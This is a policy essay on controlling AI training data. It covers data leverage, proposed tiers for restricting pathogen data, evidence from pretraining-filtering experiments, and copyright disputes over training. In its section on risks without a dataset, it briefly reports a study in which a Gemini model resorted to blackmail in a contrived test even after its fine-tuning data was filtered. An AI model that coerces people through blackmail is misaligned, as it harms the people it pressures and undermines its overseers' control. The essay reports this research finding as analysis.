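A stock is a fixed collection of data, such as an archive of satellite images. Its owner can bargain only until a developer has trained on it, because the model's weights then contain what the model learned and the owner has nothing left to withhold. A flow is data that people or machines keep producing. If the older data loses its value, the developer has to return for more, and the owner can change the terms or refuse.

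A flow of new data gives lasting leverage only if a single institution controls access to it. Sensors in factories and household devices constantly produce new data, but they belong to thousands of firms, and nobody can set terms for all of them.

Ukraine's drone footage comes closest to meeting both conditions. Ukraine lets American AI partners train on millions of combat videos without giving them copies, and a centre in the Ministry of Defence controls access and can revoke it. Electronic warfare changes so quickly that a model trained on footage from 2023 was much less useful in 2025, so the partners have a continuing reason to keep to Ukraine's terms.

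Health data is continually renewed, but it can still act like a fixed stock. Britain's National Health Service produces new patient records every day, and a centralised version of them would have a single legal custodian. But a developer might learn so much from one large training run that it could do without updates for years. New records only give the custodian leverage if the model gets noticeably worse without them. The Protein Data Bank, the archive of protein structures behind DeepMind's AlphaFold, would be very hard to replace, but scientists around the world built it as an open resource, and many might not have contributed to one that a single country controlled.

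The stage at which a developer uses the data also affects the owner's leverage. guywj considers pre-training the worst stage for lasting leverage. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, is somewhat better because developers repeat it. Retrieval is better still because the model looks things up in a live database each time it answers, and the owner can cut off access at any time.

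Most general training data doesn't meet the two conditions. The existing web is a stock, and new pages come from millions of publishers. Expert data is a flow, but several vendors compete to supply it. This suggests a narrower role for a public trust than the one Chan and colleagues describe. The trust could leave the existing web alone and try to become the only legal source of some kinds of new data, such as human feedback. That would still require a law, and developers could respond by using more synthetic data.

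Control over live access would also do little about the most serious risks. If a news archive cut off a developer for breaking its safety terms, the developer's chatbot would give less up-to-date answers about current events, but the underlying model would be just as good at finding software vulnerabilities.

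## The case for controlling only hazardous data

A narrower proposal restricts only data that would help a model gain a specific dangerous capability. Its supporters have developed it mostly for biology, where they worry that AI could help someone design a more dangerous virus. The most useful data for that purpose comes from laboratories, and much of it doesn't exist yet. Access to unpublished laboratory results is much easier to control than access to the public web.

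The proposal mainly targets specialised biological models. Some of these are similar in design to language models but learn from DNA instead of text, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects such tools to keep depending on large biological datasets. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the report's chapter on data.

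Biological models are much smaller than frontier language models, so a rule based on chips or FLOP could easily miss them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) argues that computing and coding skill are becoming easier to get, while good biological data still takes money and expertise to produce. It concludes that data controls may be among the most effective ways to keep dangerous biological abilities from spreading.

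### Biosecurity Data Levels

In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. Around a conference for the meeting's 50th anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI such as bioweapons development. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*, built on that appeal by asking governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. The longer paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues sorts biological data into five tiers, the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

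| Level | What the data could teach a model | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in a broad class of viruses | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits that matter for outbreaks in animals | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits that make viruses dangerous to people | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse | Screening in advance |

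The vast majority of biological data would be in BDL-0. A dataset's level depends on the ability it could give a model, so two datasets about the same virus could have different levels. These levels don't correspond to the biosafety levels that laboratories use, despite the similar name.

The restrictions would cover only newly created data. Data already on public websites would stay there, which avoids the hopeless task of recalling copies but leaves every existing dataset available for training.

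Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. A scientist would classify a project's data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body, and the rules would apply to private companies as well as government-funded researchers. Until Congress acts, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, could set a first version of the rules for its grantees.

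Classifying the data would be difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because people can interpret that phrase very differently. But their own tiers cover data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn certain things. They call the tiers preliminary and expect the board to replace such wording with objective criteria, such as particular virus families and amounts of data. Developing those criteria would take substantial scientific work, because researchers have tested how only a few types of data affect what models can do.

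Even an imperfect list could help developers. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote both papers, told Axios that some developers have voluntarily excluded viral data but had to guess what to leave out.

### Trusted research environments

For the two highest tiers, Bloomfield and colleagues would rely on trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where researchers can analyse sensitive data without taking a copy away. Health researchers already use them, including OpenSAFELY in England, which gives access to health records, and an American collection of COVID-19 patient data.

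Applied to pathogen data, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator checks the researcher's identity, training and institution, and approves the project.
2. The researcher sends code to the secure system, which has no incoming internet connection and limits what software anyone can install.
3. The code runs on the data, and the system keeps a record of each job.
4. A reviewer checks the results for private or hazardous information before they leave.

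This arrangement deals with much of the copy problem, because the researcher never holds the files. It resembles Ukraine's system for letting foreign partners train on its drone footage. Exporting a trained model could still spread dangerous abilities, so Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid researchers to export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. For other models, the operator could require safety tests before release and restrictions on later use. A developer would have good reason to accept those terms if it couldn't get the data anywhere else.

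Nobody seems to have shown that this works for large AI training runs. The health systems handle ordinary statistical research well, but training a large model would require a secure environment with many specialised chips, perhaps supplied by a cloud company. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the cost and want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use for a fee. Some of the safeguards they list are also unfinished, such as durably hiding data from the people who run the computers, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

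### What happens when developers leave data out

If hazardous data matters as much as supporters of controlling it think, a model trained without it should be noticeably worse at the dangerous task and about as good at everything else. Developers have trained two biological models this way. They excluded many viral proteins from the training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model. For Evo 2, a DNA model, they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The filtering made ESM3 substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and hardly any worse on other proteins. Evo 2 did badly on similar tasks for human viruses, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, it is hard to say how much of that came from the filtering.

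In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with a filter and one without as a control. The simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A more selective filter passed flagged documents to a small model for a second check and used less than 1% of the training compute.

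The filtered models did much worse on a public set of harmless questions related to biological weapons. When the format prevented them from comparing the possible answers, they did no better than guessing. They did not appear to lose general knowledge. Fan and colleagues had removed a similar share of ordinary web text and found almost no effect, so the subject of the removed data seems to matter much more than its volume.

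O'Brien and colleagues focused mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Developers usually protect these models by training them to refuse dangerous requests or by trying to remove dangerous knowledge after training, but others can undo both fairly easily. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with the usual protections.

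Anthropic's result was weaker. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then compared models trained with and without them. On a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the model lost a third of its margin over guessing. Scores on tests of harmless capabilities didn't fall significantly. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above guessing, so the experiment can't show how well filtering would work on a model that would otherwise score much higher.

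The search for a good classifier also shows how hard it is to define hazardous text. The method that best identified harmful documents in a test set written by AI did poorly on real training data. Adding it as a second check produced a model that scored slightly higher on the test of harmful capabilities than a model trained without filtering.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. One of them, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out individual medical tokens rather than whole documents. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were filtered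 instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored about the same as guessing on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

In October 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere reported a similar pattern in protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In both groups, larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the filtered models gained only about 36% as much from scale as the unfiltered ones, compared with 99% on other proteins. The 36% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, and each model was trained only once. The tests also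 measured knowledge of viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

The evidence near frontier scale is thinner and less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model trained on a reduced amount of biology data, with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but no such reduction. The researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests, but gpt-oss performed about as well as its general ability would predict. Reducing biology data is a weaker measure than removing it, and the two models differed in other ways, so this isn't a fair test of strict filtering. Still, a modest reduction doesn't seem to achieve much in a capable model.

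### Filtering together with access limits

Maiwald and colleagues also found that later training on the missing data can restore much of the ability that filtering removed. Filtering therefore works best when other people can't easily get that data. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get than the compute for further training, and note that the harmless questions and texts used in their study cost over $200,000 to produce.

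Some developers have cited filtering as a reason it is safe to release a model openly, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, worries that companies are treating filtering as a complete solution and doubts that even aggressive filtering will keep working as models improve. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that restricting the data itself would make open release less risky. If so, their proposal could help open-source developers, who might otherwise face pressure to withhold their models.

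Controlling access to the models is another option. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from the biosecurity group NTI|bio to base access to biological AI tools on their level of risk. AI agents that write software could weaken that approach by rebuilding restricted tools. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can do this from limited public information, and AISI expects them to get better at it. Even an agent that can write the missing code can't look up laboratory measurements that nobody has published. Restricting data may therefore remain useful for longer than restricting models, unless developers find good model-generated substitutes for the data.

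### A threshold for data and compute together

The United States briefly had a rule based on both data and compute. Until it was revoked in January 2025, Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of certain models to report to the federal government on their training, security measures and safety tests. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

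The lower threshold made sense because a specialised model can be very good at biology with a fraction of the compute that a frontier language model needs, but it was still too high to cover some research models. The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained had 3 billion parameters and processed about 315 billion tokens. By the usual formula, its training used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 6% of the threshold.

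The order's description of the data was also broad. A model trained entirely on harmless plant genes was subject to the same threshold as one trained on dangerous viruses, so a developer gained nothing under the rule by leaving viral data out. A model trained on two-thirds English text and one-third biological sequences would presumably have come under the higher threshold, regardless of its capabilities.

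The Biosecurity Data Levels could improve on this. A new rule might cover any model trained on data from the upper tiers, perhaps with a low compute threshold to exclude trivial models. If developers could use that data only inside a trusted research environment, the regulator could check the environment's logs to see who had trained on it and how much compute they used, rather than rely on the developer's own account. This check would work only for data that had never leaked or been public.

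### Objections and replies

Open databases have helped biologists enormously, and many biologists will dislike any new barrier. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that open access speeds up discovery and should remain the norm. Pannu told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post the riskiest data where downloads are anonymous. The practical objection is harder to answer, because NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and researchers often have no good way to appeal. The proposal includes deadlines and appeals to address these problems, but a deadline only helps if the reviewers have enough time and staff to meet it.

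Delays would matter most at the start of an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the proposal to early 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the virus on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Moderna and BioNTech were using that genome and early laboratory studies to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposed tiers might have restricted some of those laboratory studies.

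The *Science* article by Bloomfield and colleagues allows for this by recommending that expert panels be able to lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before the panel had met. An automatic exception for newly discovered human viruses would be faster, but it would also release some of the data that the rules most need to protect, and nobody could withdraw that data after the outbreak.

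A third objection is that the rules come too late, because so much pathogen data is already public. Restricting only new data still makes sense if it will be much more useful to a model than existing data, as Bloomfield and colleagues think it will be. Their highest tiers focus on experiments that link a virus's genes to what it does. These experiments are expensive, and gene sequences alone can't easily replace them.

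The filtering experiments provide only indirect support for this. They mostly removed sequences or text that anyone can already download, and Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data for protein models is public. The results show that having data on a subject matters a great deal to a model, but not how much a model would lose if it had all the existing data and none of next year's.

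Models might also learn the restricted ability from data that the rules still allow, though the evidence is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses, the models lost ability mostly on those groups, which suggests that they couldn't easily infer the missing material from the rest. But some of the lost ability returned after further training on permitted data alone. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) also found that a filtered DNA model may retain some of the information its developers meant to exclude.

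Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict important properties of viruses from sequences alone. They say the tiers will need revision if models generalise well enough from unrestricted data, and they propose to keep testing which data matters and update the rules. But stricter rules would cover more of the data that ordinary biologists use, which would make the proposal less narrow and therefore less attractive.

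### Risks without a dataset to withhold

Controlling only hazardous data works when a dangerous ability is closely tied to a fairly small body of data. General reasoning is not, because a model learns to plan, write software and work for long periods without supervision from its whole training set, and then from large amounts of reinforcement learning. Removing everything that contributes to those abilities would leave a model with little practical use. Even in the Anthropic experiment, filtering out weapons information too aggressively began to reduce performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

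Filtering also seems better at removing knowledge than at changing how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from relatively few documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge. Chen and colleagues hope that removing papers about deception and sabotage might make models less likely to attempt deception or sabotage, but they didn't test this.

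Work on a later stage of training gives some reason to doubt that controlling only hazardous data would be enough. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied fine-tuning on example answers written by another model. Removing the examples that showed a bad behaviour often failed to remove the behaviour. For instance, a version of Google's Gemini still resorted to blackmail in a contrived test after this filtering. For some sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers eliminated the blackmail, while deleting the prompts did not.

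Data controls would also limit general-purpose frontier models less than specialised biological ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that reasons well and has a search tool could use information that is already public in a similar way. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's latest flagship model remained highly capable on biology tests. Restricting new pathogen data wouldn't remove what such a model has already learned, so its developer would still have to rely on refusals and on classifiers that block dangerous requests.

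## The case for leaving training data free to use

Some opponents of data control object to it in principle, because they think developers should be able to train on published work without permission and governments should deal with the harms of AI by other means. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, has argued this at length. Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work widely read, agrees with much of it. So do AI companies, which would save money if training data were free to use. Most of these arguments are about copyright licensing, not safety, so they apply better to some data controls than to others.

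### Learning and copying

Search engines copy huge numbers of web pages to build their indexes. American courts rejected copyright owners' argument that this was infringement and called it fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. EFF's *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) argues that training is also fair use, because the developer copies texts to extract statistical patterns from them, not to republish them. The law professor Matthew Sag describes training as "nonexpressive" in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), meaning roughly that the copying doesn't deliver the author's words to a new reader.

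In a 2025 filing to the US government, *RFI Response Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Authors Alliance recommends legislation that explicitly recognises training as fair use. OpenAI asked Britain for a broad text-and-data-mining exception, which would let developers copy works for automated analysis without permission. The US Justice Department has also told a court that training is fair use, according to Constantin's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (2026).

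The comparison with search engines is imperfect because a search engine sends readers to the original page, while a chatbot may answer the question so well that they never visit it. Models also memorise some passages and can reproduce them, though Fan and colleagues found less memorisation of copyrighted text when they left sites that block AI crawlers out of the training data. Biga (2026) points out in *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, that copyright still applies to what a model produces. Copyright therefore addresses the worry about memorised passages, but it doesn't help a publisher that loses readers to paraphrased answers.

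EFF also warns that requiring permission to analyse text would hurt scientists, who use software to search for patterns in thousands of papers. Lawmakers can exempt research, as the EU has done, but an exemption only helps if researchers know what it covers. Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open licences, told the European Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) that the EU's exceptions are uncertain enough to hold back public-interest research.

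### Licensing costs and competition

EFF argues that if developers had to license all their training data, only the largest companies could afford to. Finding the owners would also be hard, because a training set contains work by millions of people, many of them anonymous. Biga calls the likely result a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which so many people can refuse permission that a valuable resource goes underused.

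An owner might also refuse to license its data to keep out a competitor. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, tried to license legal summaries from Westlaw, a dominant legal database, to train a rival search tool. Westlaw refused and sued, and the lawsuit put Ross out of business, according to Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025), a republished EFF article. An appeals court ruled for Westlaw's owner in September 2026, a decision that Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises. The dispute is good evidence that control over data can protect an incumbent, though it involved a refusal to license, not a high price.

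Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Under these assumptions, the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 would cost about $24 billion. The data would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten developers they examined, and more than all of it for three.

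Kandpal and Raffel conclude that developers owe writers money, which is nearly the opposite of EFF's view. Their figure is what it would cost to have the training data written again. A licence should cost much less, since News Corp, for example, can license the same archive to both OpenAI and Meta and still sell newspapers.

Actual prices are lower but still too high for most small developers. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker compiled from press reports, lists News Corp's deal with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, Reddit's deal with Google at about $60 million a year, and *The New York Times*'s deal with Amazon at $20–25 million a year. The companies haven't confirmed most of these figures. At those rates, licensing all three sources would cost a developer roughly $130 million a year and supply only a small part of the text it needs.

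These prices probably overstate the cost of training rights alone, because many deals also let a chatbot show current articles in its answers. The *Times*'s deal covers both uses, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025).

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public data deals, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) also found a fairly concentrated market across 78 deals. But these buyers chose to pay while most developers were training on web text without a licence, so the deals can't show who could afford to pay if everyone had to, or how the price would change.

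Collective licences might make paying easier for smaller companies. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first customer of one that bases payments partly on how much an AI product uses each publisher's work (Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Publishers in the SPUR coalition, which the *New York Times* has joined, want common standards for licensing deals (Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Paying by use works well when a model looks up an article to answer a question, but it is much harder for training because nobody can yet reliably trace an answer back to the texts that shaped it.

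The argument about competition is less persuasive for frontier models. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can probably find another $130 million for data, and the cost of chips already excludes most others. Licensing would do more harm to start-ups and non-commercial projects whose models are far below any compute threshold. A government could spare them by applying a licensing rule only above such a threshold.

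Developers of fully open models are also easier to challenge than companies that keep their data secret, because copyright owners can see what is in published training data. Owners have already used American takedown rules against the Pile, a well-known open dataset.

### How well openly licensed text works

A developer could avoid most of these costs by training only on text that anyone may reuse, such as old books, government documents and openly licensed software. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of such text, mainly in English, from 30 sources and used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, including Llama 1, on more than half of the tests. It did well on academic questions and code but worse on everyday common sense, possibly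 because the collection contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

The models it beat were already old. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most of the tests, and the Common Pile has far less text than that. To train their second model on two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues went through the same mixture about twice, using some sources up to 16 times.

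Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, made a more direct comparison. They trained models with the same design and 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from different datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Average score, 11 tests | Average score, 9 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages, mixed or unknown licences | 57% | 64% |
| MixtureVitae | Mostly permissively licensed text, much of it synthetic | 56% | 59% |
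| Comma | Filtered text from the Common Pile | 50% | 56% |
| Common Corpus (English part) | Permissively licensed text | 47% | 53% |

The last column excludes two tests on which models do better if their training text resembles instructions or worked reasoning. MixtureVitae contains a lot of such text, and its near tie with FineWeb-Edu comes almost entirely from those two tests. *MixtureVitae* (2025) also reports that the dataset's lead over other permissively licensed datasets grows with model size.

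It is unclear how much MixtureVitae depends on unlicensed work. Kandpal and colleagues excluded text written by language models because it is legally unsettled whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Some of MixtureVitae's performance may therefore come indirectly, through model-written text, from the kind of work it was meant to replace.

How much a data rule burdens developers seems to depend on whether owners have to opt out or opt in. Fan and colleagues' model lost almost no general knowledge under the opt-outs they tested, though it got worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at rejecting misleading claims. Under an opt-in rule, developers would have only openly licensed text and whatever they could buy. The table suggests that this would burden them considerably more, and Nezhurina and colleagues found that the gaps between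 most datasets widened as models grew. EFF's warnings therefore apply much more to opt-in rules than to opt-outs.

### Small languages and cultures

Developers can do without some English text because there is so much of it. They have less to spare in smaller languages, and Biga argues that restrictions can make it risky or illegal to digitise local archives for training. A country that restricts training might then end up with models that handle its language and culture poorly.

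Openly licensed text would not fill the gap for most languages. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a collection of 154 billion openly licensed tokens in German. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 7.7 billion parameters, and German is one of the better-supplied languages.

Opt-outs seem to have done less damage so far. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model from Switzerland, removed text from sites that now block AI crawlers, including text collected before the block. *Apertus* (2025) reports a larger loss of tokens in English than in the multilingual data. Still, a language with only a few newspapers could lose much of its recent journalism if one or two of them opted out.

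Biga defends the EU's opt-out system against mandatory licensing. His central estimate is that unrestricted data mining would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035, and that the opt-out system would preserve €942 billion of this. The estimate assumes that an opt-in system would slow AI development substantially, and Meta has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The €258 billion loss from opt-outs is also hard to explain if removing the sites that use them barely affects a model's general knowledge, although legal uncertainty could account for some of it.

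In the article that Techdirt republished, EFF also argues that generative AI suits traditions built on remixing, such as hip hop and collage, and that limiting the training data would make the tools less useful to these artists. It adds that new developers need access to data to build models with fewer social biases.

Free access doesn't guarantee good coverage, because someone still has to digitise the archives. A public library that does this and releases the results under an open licence might help a small language more than a rule that only lets developers copy what is already online.

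### Regulating outputs and developers instead

EFF accepts that AI may cost people their jobs but thinks copyright is the wrong remedy. It prefers laws aimed at particular problems, such as stronger competition, privacy and labour laws. It opposes even some disclosure rules, including California's AB 412, arguing that small developers couldn't comply. Creative Commons would similarly address deepfakes through people's rights over their own likeness rather than copyright.

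The same reasoning applies fairly well to frontier AI. A developer could pay for every text it used and still build a model that helps people attack computer networks. California's reporting duties apply to a large enough model regardless of how its developer obtained the data, so they address the danger more directly than a copyright licence would.

In its 2025 filing to the White House, OpenAI asked for both a "freedom to learn" from copyrighted material and strict limits on exports of AI chips to China, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* reports. It also warned that the United States could lose its lead if American companies' access to data were restricted while Chinese firms' access was not, according to TechSpot. Both requests suit OpenAI commercially, since data controls would raise its own costs and chip controls mostly burden its foreign competitors.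 They are also consistent with the view that compute is a better lever than training data.

### The replies

Rights holders and safety advocates both disagree with EFF, but for different reasons. Rights holders want to decide who uses their work and to be paid for it. Phelan's petition to the British Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, calls for developers to disclose the works they train on so that creators can negotiate licences and enforce their rights. The copyright blogger Kip Currier, replying to EFF, argued that free use itself gives wealthy companies an unfair advantage at creators' expense. The largest companies could gain most from paying nothing, as Currier argues, even if EFF is right that licensing fees would hurt small developers most.

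However, payments may not reach the people who did the work. Only six of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected mention sharing revenue with contributors, and the only known payment under those terms was $2,500. Reddit made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid none of it to the volunteers who wrote the posts. This supports EFF's doubts about who would benefit, but it is also a reason to write better contracts. Creative Commons would instead use a levy to fund open information generally, without giving each author a right to payment.

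For many large publishers, the dispute is partly about price. Everything-PR counts five companies, including News Corp and the *Times*, that license their work to some AI companies while suing others. Once a developer agrees to pay, most of these publishers have no further reason to stop it from training on their work.

Safety advocates want to restrain dangerous development, which payment alone wouldn't do. Their published arguments are mostly about other questions, but they suggest two replies to EFF. One is that rules on outputs can come too late, for example if someone steals a model before its release. Sastry and colleagues also make this point in their case for governing compute.

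A narrow restriction on hazardous data avoids most of EFF's objections. The pathogen-data rules that Bloomfield and colleagues propose wouldn't restrict newspapers, novels or websites in small languages. They also don't depend on copyright, so they would apply whether or not anyone owns the data.

Publishers and safety regulators could want opposite outcomes from the same sale. A publisher might license its archive to a reckless developer that paid well, while a regulator would want to stop that developer and might not mind a careful one using the archive for free.

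## Can data owners lawfully refuse? Copyright rulings and licensing regimes

Data owners can set terms, whether for money or for safety, only if they can refuse to let a developer use their data. For published text, the main legal basis for refusing is copyright, which lets an owner forbid copying unless an exception applies. Training involves copying because a developer has to download and store a text before a model can learn from it. Whether the owner can refuse therefore depends mostly on the exceptions, which differ between countries.

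Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the facts, so it covers a newspaper article but may not cover a table of laboratory measurements. It therefore gives little control over the pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict.

### The American fair-use test

American courts weigh four factors when they decide whether unauthorised copying is fair use:

1. The purpose of the use. It helps the copier if the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original.
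2. The nature of the work. Creative writing gets more protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the copier took.
4. The effect on the market for the work, which can include the market for licences.

Courts have no formula for combining the four fair use factors. According to Ohio State University Libraries, the first and fourth factors played a large role in the main AI rulings so far. Developers tend to do well on the first, so owners need a strong case on the fourth.

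The fourth factor is partly circular. If developers would otherwise pay for licences, unpaid training costs owners a fee, which looks like harm. But owners are only entitled to the fee if training isn't fair use, which is what the court has to decide. Judges have handled this differently. In a 2025 ruling against the start-up Ross Intelligence, the trial judge considered the effect on a potential market for AI training data. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, concludes from a later case against Meta that courts may not presume such a market exists and that owners must prove both the market and the harm.

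Each new licensing deal is therefore also evidence that a market for training licences exists, so a developer that pays one publisher may weaken its argument that it owes nothing to others. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief against OpenAI that "robust" markets for these licences already exist.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The clearest victory for a data owner came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross, the start-up that Westlaw had refused a licence. The Third Circuit is a federal appeals court whose rulings bind trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

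Ross wanted a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, Ross needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to irrelevant. Its writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short editorial summaries of the points of law in an opinion. The trial judge examined 2,830 headnotes and found that the memos had copied 2,243 of them so closely that no reasonable juror could find otherwise.

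In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, to build a direct competitor to Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool.

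Ross's system only returned passages from about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns, and was not generative. A chatbot trained on trillions of tokens, with Westlaw as a tiny part, would raise different questions about purpose and market harm. The ruling supports a fairly narrow right to refuse a rival that uses an owner's material to build a substitute for the owner's product.

People on both sides nevertheless expect the ruling to matter more widely. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court took care to distinguish generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, sided with rights holders in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance thinks the court misapplied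 the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The worry is reasonable for headnotes, because Westlaw tells its editors to follow the court's language where they can. If courts protect text this close to its factual source, owners of other terse reference material may be able to refuse developers too.

The case also shows how slow it is to enforce a refusal in court. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 and won its appeal in 2026, long after Ross had gone out of business. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time.

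### Two rulings on language models

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in copyright cases about language models within two days of each other. Both sided with the developer on training itself, but for different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use because it was "quintessentially transformative", as Fortune (2025) reported. The authors argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup thought this was no different from complaining that schools teach children to write well. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them.

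Under that reasoning, an author who sells books to the public can do very little to stop a developer from buying one copy at the shop price and training on it. The author could withhold the book from sale, but few authors would want to.

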